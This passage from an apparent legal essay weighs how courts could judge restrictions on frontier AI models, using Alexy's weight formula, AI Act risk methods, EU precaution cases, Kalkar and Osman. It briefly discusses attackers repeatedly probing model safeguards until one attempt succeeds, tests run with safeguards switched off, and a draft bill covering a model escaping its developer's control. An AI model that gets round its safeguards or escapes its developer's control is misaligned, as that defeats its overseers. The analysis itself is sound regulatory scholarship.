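Counting people on both sides produces the opposite mistake. On the original scale, a death scores only four times as much as a light annoyance, so five annoyed people outweigh one death. In the virus example, a light loss to each of a million users would score 1,000,000, while 90 expected deaths would score 360. To avoid this, the regulator would have to decide how much inconvenience equals a death. Transport ministries do something similar when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its price. Constitutional judges are much less used to doing this, and Germany also bans weighing lives against each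 other.

A legislature could instead exclude catastrophe from the balancing and make a separate rule for it. Alexy allows for this in a note, where he says that a principle of infinite abstract weight acts as an absolute constraint. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act's list of prohibited AI uses in a similar way, comparing it to the top zone of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a British safety principle. Risks in that zone are intolerable, whatever reasonable precautions a company takes. In the zone below, a company may go ahead once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth, and society tolerates the remaining risk because the product is useful.

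Giving mass death infinite weight is too blunt by itself. Infinity multiplied by one in a billion is still infinity, so a court would have to forbid every release that carried any chance of mass death. It would also have no way to decide a case in which withholding the model might lead to a catastrophe too, for instance because the people who defend a power grid needed it. A workable rule has to specify how probable the catastrophe must be, and whoever sets that threshold has to consider what would be lost as a result.

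So a separate rule means doing the weighing earlier. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this general kind, without numerical weights. It combines definitional balancing, which sets a general priority between rights for a given type of conflict, with defeasible reasoning, which allows new facts to overturn the usual conclusion. A rule against releasing models with a certain dangerous ability could then be set aside if, for example, an equally dangerous model was already in circulation.

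### Two methods designed for the AI Act

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, apply Alexy's formula to the draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk (prohibited), high risk (strict duties), limited risk (mainly transparency duties) and minimal risk (no duties). They object that the draft assigned these categories by broad area of use. They propose first describing a realistic scenario, including the sources of danger, the people and values exposed to them, what makes those people vulnerable, and existing protections, and then using the formula to check whether the category suits the scenario.

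They score a prohibition at 16, high-risk duties at 4, limited-risk duties at 2 and no duties at 1. They score the importance of the threatened value from 1 (light) to 16 (major), and leave out reliability to keep the explanation simple. Their test case is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It serves public safety, which has an abstract weight of 4. It threatens the principle that people are punished only for their own guilt, which scores 4 for both importance and abstract weight. For a prohibition, the calculation is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4.

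Under Alexy's version, a prohibition with a result of 4 would fail the test. Novelli and colleagues accept any result from 1 to 4, because they follow ALARP's principle that a precaution's burdens may exceed its benefits so long as the difference is not gross. Their approach therefore favours restrictions more than Alexy's does, and this makes it suitable for irreversible dangers.

However, Novelli and colleagues' method has a serious gap for unlikely catastrophes. It assigns scenarios to risk categories using a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. The lowest band runs from 0 to 20 per cent, and a harm of the highest severity in that band counts as limited risk. A model with a 19 per cent chance of causing a million deaths would therefore be classed as limited risk. The draft Act put chatbots in the same category, and mostly required their providers to tell people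 that they were talking to a machine. Novelli and colleagues did not design the grid for catastrophes, and they accept that others might draw some of its lines differently.

The second step of their method could correct this, but it might overcorrect. If mass death scores 16 and the abstract weights are equal, only a prohibition would pass. A prohibition gives 16/16 = 1, which is just acceptable, while high-risk duties give 4/16 = 1/4, which is too soft. The likelihood of the harm should affect the score of 16, but Novelli and colleagues do not say by how much.

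Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, start from the final Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The Act does not explain how to combine them. Gil Gasiola and colleagues think expected loss is not enough on its own, partly because an extremely severe but improbable harm can come out as minimal. Whether it does depends on how severity is measured. A 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, but the same danger comes to only 0.004 if severity is scored on a scale that stops at 4.

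Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implies a severity-first approach. A regulator first asks how bad the harm could be, and estimates its probability only for systems above a certain severity. The order can matter because a regulator that began with probability might dismiss the risk of a biological weapon before asking how many people it could kill. If the probability of a severe harm is very low, the regulator may impose mandatory requirements instead of a ban, though they do not specify a threshold for "very low". Under this approach, a regulator could not ignore a one in a thousand chance of a million deaths, but would not have to ban the model.

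The evidence from the AI Act for considering severity before probability is weaker than it looks. The Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable the harm is. But those cameras certainly affect everyone they scan, so the ban does not show how the legislature would treat a severe harm that will probably never happen. The Act's risk categories also apply to AI systems with particular uses, while the most capable general-purpose models have their own chapter, so the argument covers frontier models only by analogy. Considering severity first is still sensible for catastrophic misuse, since nobody can measure the probability well.

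The same two dangers come out very differently under each method:

| Method | A 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths | The certain death of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Alexy's formula, with an abstract weight of 1 and reliable evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Expected loss | 1,000 deaths | 1 death |
| Novelli and colleagues' grid | Limited risk | Unacceptable risk |
| Gil Gasiola and colleagues' severity-first approach | Severe enough to investigate, then a ban or strict duties | If severe enough to investigate, no reason to relax a ban |
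| Absolute rule against mass death | Forbidden, unless the rule sets a minimum probability | Not covered |

The grid's result is the hardest to defend, because it ranks the single death above a danger with a thousand times the expected loss.

### Risk hacking

Gil Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company measures risk in whichever way makes its product look safest. A developer could measure the chance that a single conversation leads to an attack. If that chance is one in a billion, the risk looks negligible. But if people have two billion conversations with the model in a year, and each carries that chance independently, the probability of at least one attack is about 86 per cent.

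A developer could also estimate probability only from past events. Because no one has yet used its model to cause a pandemic, the estimate would be zero, and collecting little data would help keep it there. Gil Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several definitions of probability, which makes it easier to notice when a definition was chosen for convenience. Regulators can skew the estimate too, for example by always using the most pessimistic one.

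The choice of scale can also bias the result. A developer would prefer a scale on which a million deaths score only 4, while a regulator that wanted a ban would prefer one that counts every death but treats the loss to users as a single moderate interference. Whoever applies the test should therefore fix the scale before seeing the results for a particular model.

### Do lives and freedoms have a common measure?

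All these methods assume that a court can measure lost lives and lost freedom on the same scale, which several critics of balancing reject. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such weighing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standard for weighing, so they decide arbitrarily or fall back on habit. He also feared that rights would lose their special protection if courts could trade them against any useful policy. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, argued that the proportionality test gives a false impression of avoiding moral reasoning. Similarly, Grégoire Webber argued in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) that the language of balancing makes a moral and political choice look technical.

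Alexy replies that judges compare how important the insult and the award of damages each are under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. The constitution gives them a common point of view, and the grades give them a common scale. When two judges disagree about a grade, they disagree about what the constitution requires, and each can give reasons. He answers Habermas that judges who argue publicly for their grades are not deciding arbitrarily. He accepts that moral argument is indispensable. In the *Titanic* case, the judges had to decide that the second insult was humiliating in order to grade it.

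This reply is convincing if the judges only have to rank the two sides. But the full formula also involves multiplication, which requires more than a ranking. In the first version of the biological weapon example, the restriction failed by 2 to 1. If the highest of the three grades of seriousness had the value 9 instead of 4, the order of the grades would be the same, but the denominator would become 9 × 1 × 1/4 = 2.25, and the restriction would pass. Alexy offers the numbers only as an illustration, and no constitution specifies whether 4 or 9 is correct.

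The objection that the harms and benefits have no common measure matters most when the probability of harm is small. Nobody needs such a measure to see that a million deaths are worse than a million people losing a chatbot. If the deaths have only a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, a court has to ask whether they would be more than a thousand times as bad, and most people would say yes without putting a value on either side. If the chance is one in a billion, the question is whether a death is more than a billion times as bad as losing a chatbot, and few people would trust their own answer.

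A court can do some rational weighing without agreeing on exact values. It can work out how many times worse the catastrophe would have to be than the loss of everyday benefits to justify the restriction, then ask whether it clearly is. If that is unclear, the case is close, and Alexy's idea of discretion for the legislature fits it well. In *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, Ríos Carrillo also defends the test against the sceptics, although he disagrees with its usual defenders.

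### Counting the benefits that a restriction takes away

A restriction can also cause deaths if it delays medical research. The weight formula compares one right with one competing interest, and Alexy notes that it needs further work when more rights or interests are involved. The simplest extension is to add up the products on each side.

When life had an abstract weight of 4, the restriction on the model passed by 4 to 2. Now suppose that the model might also help scientists find treatments for deadly diseases, and that the evidence for this is as weak as the evidence of misuse. A government that gives great abstract weight to the lives of an attacker's victims must give the same weight to the lives of patients. The patients' lives add 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 to the top line, and the restriction fails by 6 to 4.

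A court that simply adds up the interests harmed by restricting a model can count the same benefit more than once. The developer's freedom to sell the model, scientists' freedom to use it and patients' health may all refer to the benefit of one new drug. The court should separate interests that the restriction harms in different ways from those that are different descriptions of the same loss.

The two methods for the AI Act both include benefits, but at different points. Novelli and colleagues treat the loss of a technology's benefits as an ancillary risk, a risk that regulation creates or increases. They would also count the dangers of whatever people use instead. Gil Gasiola and colleagues first weigh the purpose of an AI system against the harm it may do, and then weigh the reduction in risk against the burden on regulators and on the companies that supply or use the system. They do not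 mention patients in the second step, though patients may lose more from a ban than the company does, so a regulator would have to make sure the first step covers them.

Only the benefits that a particular restriction takes away should count against it. A model may be very useful to medicine, but if vetted scientists keep full access, restricting everyone else takes away little of that benefit. A delay usually postpones benefits without destroying them, though patients who die in the meantime never receive them. If a model would help save 2,000 lives a year, a three-month delay could lead to about 500 more deaths.

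Better cyber defence should be subtracted from the risk of misuse because it reduces the same danger. Suppose that releasing a model adds 0.10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, because attackers use it, but removes 0.06 points, because defenders use it to repair their systems. The net increase of 0.04 points should then be weighed against the model's other benefits. Including better cyber defence among those benefits would count it twice. Giving defenders early access could reduce the net increase further.

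Anyone who discounts a possible harm by its probability should discount possible benefits in the same way. Developers sometimes say that a model could help cure cancer, but that prediction may be as speculative as the prediction of an AI-designed virus. The time that the model saves programmers is much more certain, so it counts nearly in full.

Comparing lives with lives first makes sense because it avoids the dispute about a common measure for lives and everyday benefits. Everyday benefits then matter most when the numbers of lives are close, but they still count in other cases. Societies accept some deaths on the road because people need to travel, and a regulator that always decided by expected deaths, however small the difference, would have to ban cars. A large enough economic loss can also shorten lives.

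In the virus example, the ban would prevent 90 more expected deaths a year than the filter. Suppose that research with the filtered model would save 300 lives a year, after discounting for the chance that it finds nothing. The filter is then clearly better, even without counting its value to ordinary users. But if each attacker's chance of success is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the ban would prevent 900 more expected deaths a year than the filter. To justify the filter, the regulator would then have to show that the ban's other costs to users make up for a net difference of 600 lives a year.

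## How much evidence of danger is enough?

In the virus example, the choice between the filter and the ban depended on whether an attacker's chance of success was one in 100,000 or one in 10,000, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell which figure is right. European courts have reviewed many decisions, mostly about food, medicines and chemicals, that authorities made under this kind of uncertainty. In EU law, courts apply the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists.

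### Antibiotics in animal feed

The leading case is Pfizer's challenge to the 1998 ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of the drug. The Council withdrew authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that doctors also used against human infections, because ministers feared that resistance would pass from animals to people and leave doctors with fewer drugs that worked. The ban covered four of the eight antibiotic feed additives on the European market, and European Voice (1999) predicted that it would cost the industry about 180 million euros a year.

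Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) describes how the Council banned the feed additive virginiamycin against the advice of the European Commission's scientific committee on animal nutrition. Denmark had banned it first, relying on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs, but warned that they might need them later. When the Commission asked for its opinion, the committee replied in July 1998 that the additive posed no immediate risk in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance came from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as further evidence of resistance transfer, and the committee answered only that this added nothing new. The Council adopted its ban as an interim measure that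 it could reconsider after more research.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, dismissed Pfizer's claim. It held that the EU institutions did not need conclusive proof of the risk or of how serious its effects would be. Nor did they have to wait until patients fell ill, since the precautionary principle was meant to prevent that. But the institutions could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. They needed independent experts to assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed, and the assessment had to provide enough scientific indications to conclude that the product posed a risk.

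The court also rejected zero risk as a standard. No scientist can prove that an additive will never harm anyone, so an authority that demanded such proof could ban any additive. The authority has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and then whether the evidence suggests that the additive exceeds it.

Ministers may depart from their scientific advisers, because the advisers have no democratic mandate, but they must then give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they reject. The Council passed this test partly because it had relied on the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. The judges held that the committee's one-line dismissal of the rat experiment was not a scientific opinion, so the Council had acted without one. They excused this as an exceptional case because the institutions already knew enough to interpret the experiment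 themselves.

Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were coming, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court replied that those patients deserved protection too, and that medicine needed as many working antibiotics as possible. It stressed that resistance was "virtually irreversible". A regulator could argue that releasing an open-weight model is virtually irreversible too.

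### How the judges tested the ban's proportionality

Even after the Council had shown a sufficient risk, the ban had to be proportionate. The Court of First Instance applied the lenient standard from the hormones case and asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate.

Pfizer said the ban would achieve little, because the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine caused most resistance. The judges held that the Council could tackle one cause without tackling the others. Pfizer also said that milder measures would have been enough, but the judges did not think the Council had to leave the additive on sale while research continued. The ban covered only the additive's use in feed, and farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, although this cost more. At the balancing stage, the court held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify substantial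 losses for some companies.

The judges described cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of proportionality in cases about risk. They checked that the institutions had considered the consequences and had made no obvious mistake, but they did not carry out a cost-benefit analysis themselves or estimate how many patients the ban would save. A court reviewing an AI restriction this way would ask whether the regulator had a scientific basis for thinking the danger unacceptable. It would not decide whether the chance of disaster was one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

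### Is precaution swallowing proportionality?

The European Commission's guidelines, *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), describe a dilemma between the freedom of individuals and companies and the need to reduce risk. According to the Commission's press release, a precautionary measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Authorities must examine the potential benefits and costs of both acting and doing nothing. They may keep the measure only while the data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is still too high to impose on society, and they must review it as new data arrive.

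For an AI model, the duty to review is probably the most important of these, because evidence about models goes out of date much faster than evidence about bacteria and pigs.

The conditions for precautionary measures are close to the proportionality test itself, and some lawyers complain that courts are merging the two principles. Precaution concerns whether the evidence is good enough for the state to act at all, while proportionality limits how far it may then go. If a court merges them, the same scientific doubt can excuse the authority from proving the danger and also excuse a harsh measure. The phrase "proportionate to the chosen level of protection" makes this worse, because if an authority chooses a very high level, only a ban will achieve it. The same problem arises when an authority states its aim too broadly.

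People who want more precaution have the opposite worry, that a cost-benefit analysis may favour whatever is easy to measure. A company can calculate its lost sales precisely, while the harm from misuse is by definition uncertain. Both complaints have some force, and separating two questions would answer much of each. The court can first ask whether the evidence gets beyond conjecture. At the balancing stage, it can then give the danger less weight if the evidence is weak, as the weight formula does with its reliability factor.

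### Glyphosate and the company's own studies

The next problem is where the evidence comes from. In France, members of the Voluntary Reapers of GMOs damaged cans of Roundup, a weedkiller containing glyphosate, in shops. When prosecuted, they argued that they had been protecting public health and that the EU's pesticide regulation breached the precautionary principle. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the regulation was valid. In *Blaise* (*Judgment in Case C-616/17*, 2019), the Court found nothing to call the regulation's validity into question.

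One of the activists' objections applies directly to AI. They thought pesticide assessments were biased because the company seeking approval supplies the safety studies itself. The Court of Justice reasoned that the company supplies them because it must prove its product is safe. If authorities had to fund the studies, taxpayers would pay for a private company's application. But authorities must consider the most reliable independent research too, and must not automatically treat the company's studies as decisive. The court also held that they must consider how a product's ingredients act together. A regulator applying this rule to AI would want to know how a model performs with the search tools and software that an attacker would connect to it.

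The Court of Justice reviewed the regulation only for manifest error, because the legislature had to reconcile health, the environment and farming in a technically complex field. Under that standard, the authority has wide discretion on scientific questions, but judges still examine its evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute about a merger in the packaging industry, the court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. The judges applied this test to the Commission's prediction of how the merged company would behave, even though the prediction involved complex economics.

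An AI developer could use the same argument against a restriction. Judges could find that the AI Office had tested an outdated version of the model, ignored a contrary experiment or drawn a conclusion about amateurs from a test on experts, though they would not decide for themselves whether the model can help to make a virus.

### The Kalkar reactor

*Pfizer* sets out when a state may restrict something dangerous, while a German case about nuclear power deals with when a state may permit it. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and this one would have used plutonium. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court doubted that parliament could leave such a serious matter to licensing officials and referred the question to the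 Federal Constitutional Court.

The German Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary according to current science and technology. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this rule in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), although it contained no numerical limits. The court reasoned that a fixed safety standard would soon be out of date, whereas a reference to current science forces the authorities to demand better protection as knowledge improves. It called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

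The judges then held that the probability of a reactor accident must be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the harm would be. Experts must be able to regard a catastrophe as practically excluded. Parliament did not have to insist on absolute certainty, because that would rule out almost every use of technology. The uncertainty that remains, called the residual risk, comes from the limits of human knowledge. Nobody can escape it, and the court held that all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society.

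Nobody could know in 1978 whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, and the court said that no legal criteria existed for deciding it. It therefore left the prediction to parliament and the government, which also had a duty to watch for new dangers and change the law if some probability of them emerged.

They can also change their minds about how much residual risk to accept. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany accelerated its exit from nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear energy objected that an accident in Japan had not undermined Germany's safety record (Kersten 2012, *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*). The Kalkar reactor, finished in the 1980s but never put into operation, had long since ceased to be part of the debate.

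### Engineers and attackers

Kalkar's standard would be very demanding for a frontier model, because a 0.1 per cent chance of a million deaths is not "practically excluded" in any ordinary sense. No EU rule requires a developer to obtain a licence, so the standard would apply indirectly, through the state's positive obligation to protect life. It is harder to say whether anyone could make the judgement about a frontier model that the court expected from nuclear engineers.

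An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and measure how often it sticks. If two independent safety systems each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, both will fail together in about one emergency in a million. This calculation is wrong if one event, such as a flood, can disable both systems, so engineers look for such common causes. It also assumes that nobody is trying to make the systems fail, as someone misusing an AI model might.

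Someone who wants to misuse a model looks for the request that its safeguards handle worst. If a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker posts the successful method online, the next 100 people may need only one attempt each. The number of people who will try depends on politics, fashion and grievances, which can't be expressed as a failure rate.

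German courts have had to consider deliberate attacks on nuclear sites. A man living near a spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into it. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court held that authorities could not simply dismiss such an attack as residual risk, and that neighbours could challenge the protection against it in court. In 2013 a court in Schleswig annulled the store's licence because officials had not properly investigated the dangers, including the crash of an Airbus A380.

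The judges asked whether the building could withstand a given kind of attack, without asking officials to predict the number of terrorists. This part of the method carries over to AI. Testers can specify an attacker's skills, time and money, and measure whether the safeguards stop that attacker. They cannot honestly turn the result into a yearly probability of catastrophe, or treat the absence of attacks so far as proof that an attack is practically excluded.

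### What the evidence shows about biological misuse

The best public experiment on biology found little effect from AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool.

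Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

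A court could easily read too much into this result. So few people completed the central tasks that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to obtain materials or connect the steps into one project. But an attacker might have more time and more skill with AI than the volunteers, and a much better model than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

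Even a precise multiplier would not give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people could make a dangerous virus without AI. A 2.6-fold increase from one person in a thousand would be far more dangerous than the same increase from one in a million. The trial also measured the average beginner, while a catastrophe might need only one unusually able person.

Under *Pfizer*, a regulator could still restrict a newer model's help with virology, but it would have to address this trial, as the Council had to address its committee's opinion. It could point out that the models tested were older and that few participants finished. It would also need positive evidence, such as test results for the new model. Without that, it would be relying only on the possibility that a better model is more dangerous, which is close to the conjecture that the court ruled out.

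Developers' own assessments provide some newer evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. The judgement on Mythos 5.2 therefore does not rule out a serious danger from known diseases. It also concerns only what the model can do, not how many people will try to use it for harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Because the company tested its own product, a regulator who followed *Blaise* would compare the result with independent work before relying on it.

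### What the evidence shows about cyber misuse

Testers have much stronger evidence of models' cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into without human help. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no weak path for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168, though its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

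Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the model can reliably break into this network. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in 20. But the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

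These conditions matter because a break-in is only one part of a catastrophe. A rough estimate for a model available as a service would be:

Expected catastrophes per year = number of people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share whose attack then breaks in × share of break-ins that cause mass harm

With invented figures, 1,000 people a year try to misuse the model, 1 per cent get past the safeguards, 90 per cent of those break in, and one break-in in 1,000 causes mass harm. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.009 expected catastrophes a year, or slightly less than one per century. Raising the break-in rate to 100 per cent would increase the result only to 0.01. If one break-in in 100 caused mass harm, the result would be 0.09, or about one catastrophe every 11 years. The institute's test helps estimate the break-in rate, which changes the result least, and the other factors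 are mostly guesses.

If OpenAI planned to publish the model's parameters, the institute's test conditions would be much closer to real-world conditions, because attackers could remove the safeguards themselves. The same test is therefore stronger evidence against an open-weight release than against a monitored service.

Reports of real attacks help with some of the missing factors, and they can change quickly. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A judge who had dismissed the danger as hypothetical in the summer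 would have had to reconsider by the end of November.

The agency also noted that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and used tools they could have obtained anyway. It blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access, among other things. Its report therefore supports better basic security and action against resellers at least as much as it supports withholding the next frontier model. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* goes further and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A court should give this official forecast weight, but it is weaker evidence than an observed attack.

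An EU court that followed *Pfizer* would probably accept the cyber evidence as enough to justify requiring safeguards or limiting access. But that evidence is far from showing a "provable or highly probable" catastrophe, which the German judges in the pharmacy case would have required for the harshest interference. Whether the evidence is enough therefore depends on the standard of proof and on who has to meet it.

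### Who has to prove what

For most products in Europe, whoever alleges a danger has to show it. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidelines, names medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. When authorities take precautionary action against any other product, they may require its producer to prove that it is not dangerous, but only case by case.

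A leaked American bill comes close to the other extreme. In October 2026 Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

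According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would then have to petition a federal court to stop the developer, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This is almost the reverse of *Pfizer*, where judges refused to choose between scientific opinions.

| Rule | What has to be shown, and by whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
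|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale, as for pesticides | The provider shows that the product is safe | The product stays off the market |
| Precaution, as in *Pfizer* | The authority shows scientific indications of an unacceptable risk | The authority may restrict the product for now |
| The strictest standard in the pharmacy case | The authority shows a provable or highly probable serious danger | The restriction fails |
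| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department shows a court an imminent risk of the listed kinds | The model stays available |

The advantage of making the provider prove safety is that it knows the model best and can afford the tests. But it cannot prove that nobody will ever misuse the model, just as Pfizer could not prove that its additive was harmless. Requiring companies to prove safety works for pesticides because the law specifies which studies they must submit. Without an agreed set of tests for AI, a cautious official could always ask for another one, and only large companies could afford to keep running them.

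If the regulator has to prove danger, a company benefits from not looking for it, unless the law requires the company to test its models and hand over the results. The AI Act requires this for models with systemic risk. The Commission may then request mitigation only if there is a "serious and substantiated concern", a standard closer to the one in *Pfizer* than to the one in the pharmacy case.

The word "imminent" is the main difficulty with Anthropic's draft. A model may give people the ability to make a weapon long before any of them decides to use it. The government could perhaps wait for signs of an attack before acting on a monitored service, but with open weights, an order that arrived when the attack was imminent would be useless. The draft also requires the same imminence whether 51 people might die or 50 million, whereas under *Kalkar* the tolerable probability falls as the possible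 harm grows.

Critics also found the required balance one-sided. The draft would have the court consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The Commission's guidelines of 2000 require authorities to examine both kinds of harm. A judge might consider the omitted harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the developer could argue that it is irrelevant because the statute does not list it.

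The draft does address a real problem, since officials can invoke a catastrophe to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks it was written by a company that a capricious government has targeted, but he still considers the bill too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it after the criticism. According to Hashim, the passage the company called "not precise enough" was the one overriding state laws, so the standard of proof may stay the same.

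A fairer rule would separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The developer would run the agreed tests and let outsiders check them, because it has the model. The regulator would have to show that the results point to a specific danger, and it would need stronger evidence for a long ban than for a short pause or a filter. Doubt that remained after testing could count in favour of releasing a monitored service, since the developer can still correct a mistake. If the release would be the first to make a dangerous ability available with open weights, remaining doubt should count in favour of waiting. The regulator would then have until a fixed date to produce better evidence or let the developer publish.

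## How does a risk spread over everyone differ from harm to one rights-holder?

When the European Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model, the provider can tell a court who it is, what it has lost and which decision caused the loss. The people put in danger if the Commission does nothing and the provider publishes the model can't tell a court any of this. Nobody knows who they are. Most of them, and quite possibly all, will never be harmed. If some are, the immediate cause will be an attacker whom neither the provider nor the Commission wanted to help.

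The two sides also have different legal claims. The provider complains of an interference, which the state has to justify at every stage of the proportionality test. Someone who fears an attack has to show that the state breached a positive obligation by doing too little. Since 1998 the European Court of Human Rights has extended that obligation from one threatened family to a region of almost three million people, but not yet to a danger like AI misuse.

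### From one family to a rubbish tip

The basic rule comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights judgment. Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher in London, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and changed his name to include Ahmet's. During 1987 someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres and jammed their front door lock with glue. The school told the police about its worries at several meetings. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet.

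The court held that the police must sometimes take practical steps to protect one person from another's crimes. The duty arises when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals". They breach the duty if they fail to do what could reasonably be expected of them. The judges rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would amount to a breach. But they also held that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who have to respect the rights of suspects too.

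The Osmans lost on this point. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times without finding him mentally ill, and nothing linked him to the vandalism. He had made threats, but the court thought they were probably aimed at other people.

English judges have disagreed about how large a "real" risk must be. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, who read *Osman* as requiring "a very high degree of risk". Ten years after he said so, the UK Supreme Court set a lower bar in *Rabone* (2012). A hospital had let a psychiatric patient go home on two days' leave, and she killed herself. Experts put her risk at 5 per cent on the first day, rising to 20 per cent by the third, and the judges accepted this as real and immediate. Even a 5 per cent risk is 50,000 times as high as a one in a million risk.

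Oddly, *Osman* leaves a state less exposed to claims when a model is released in the form that is harder to control. A company that monitors its service might notice a customer planning to kill a particular person and tell the police, who would then have the knowledge that triggers the duty to protect that person. If the same customer runs an open-weight model at home, nobody sees the requests and the duty probably never arises.

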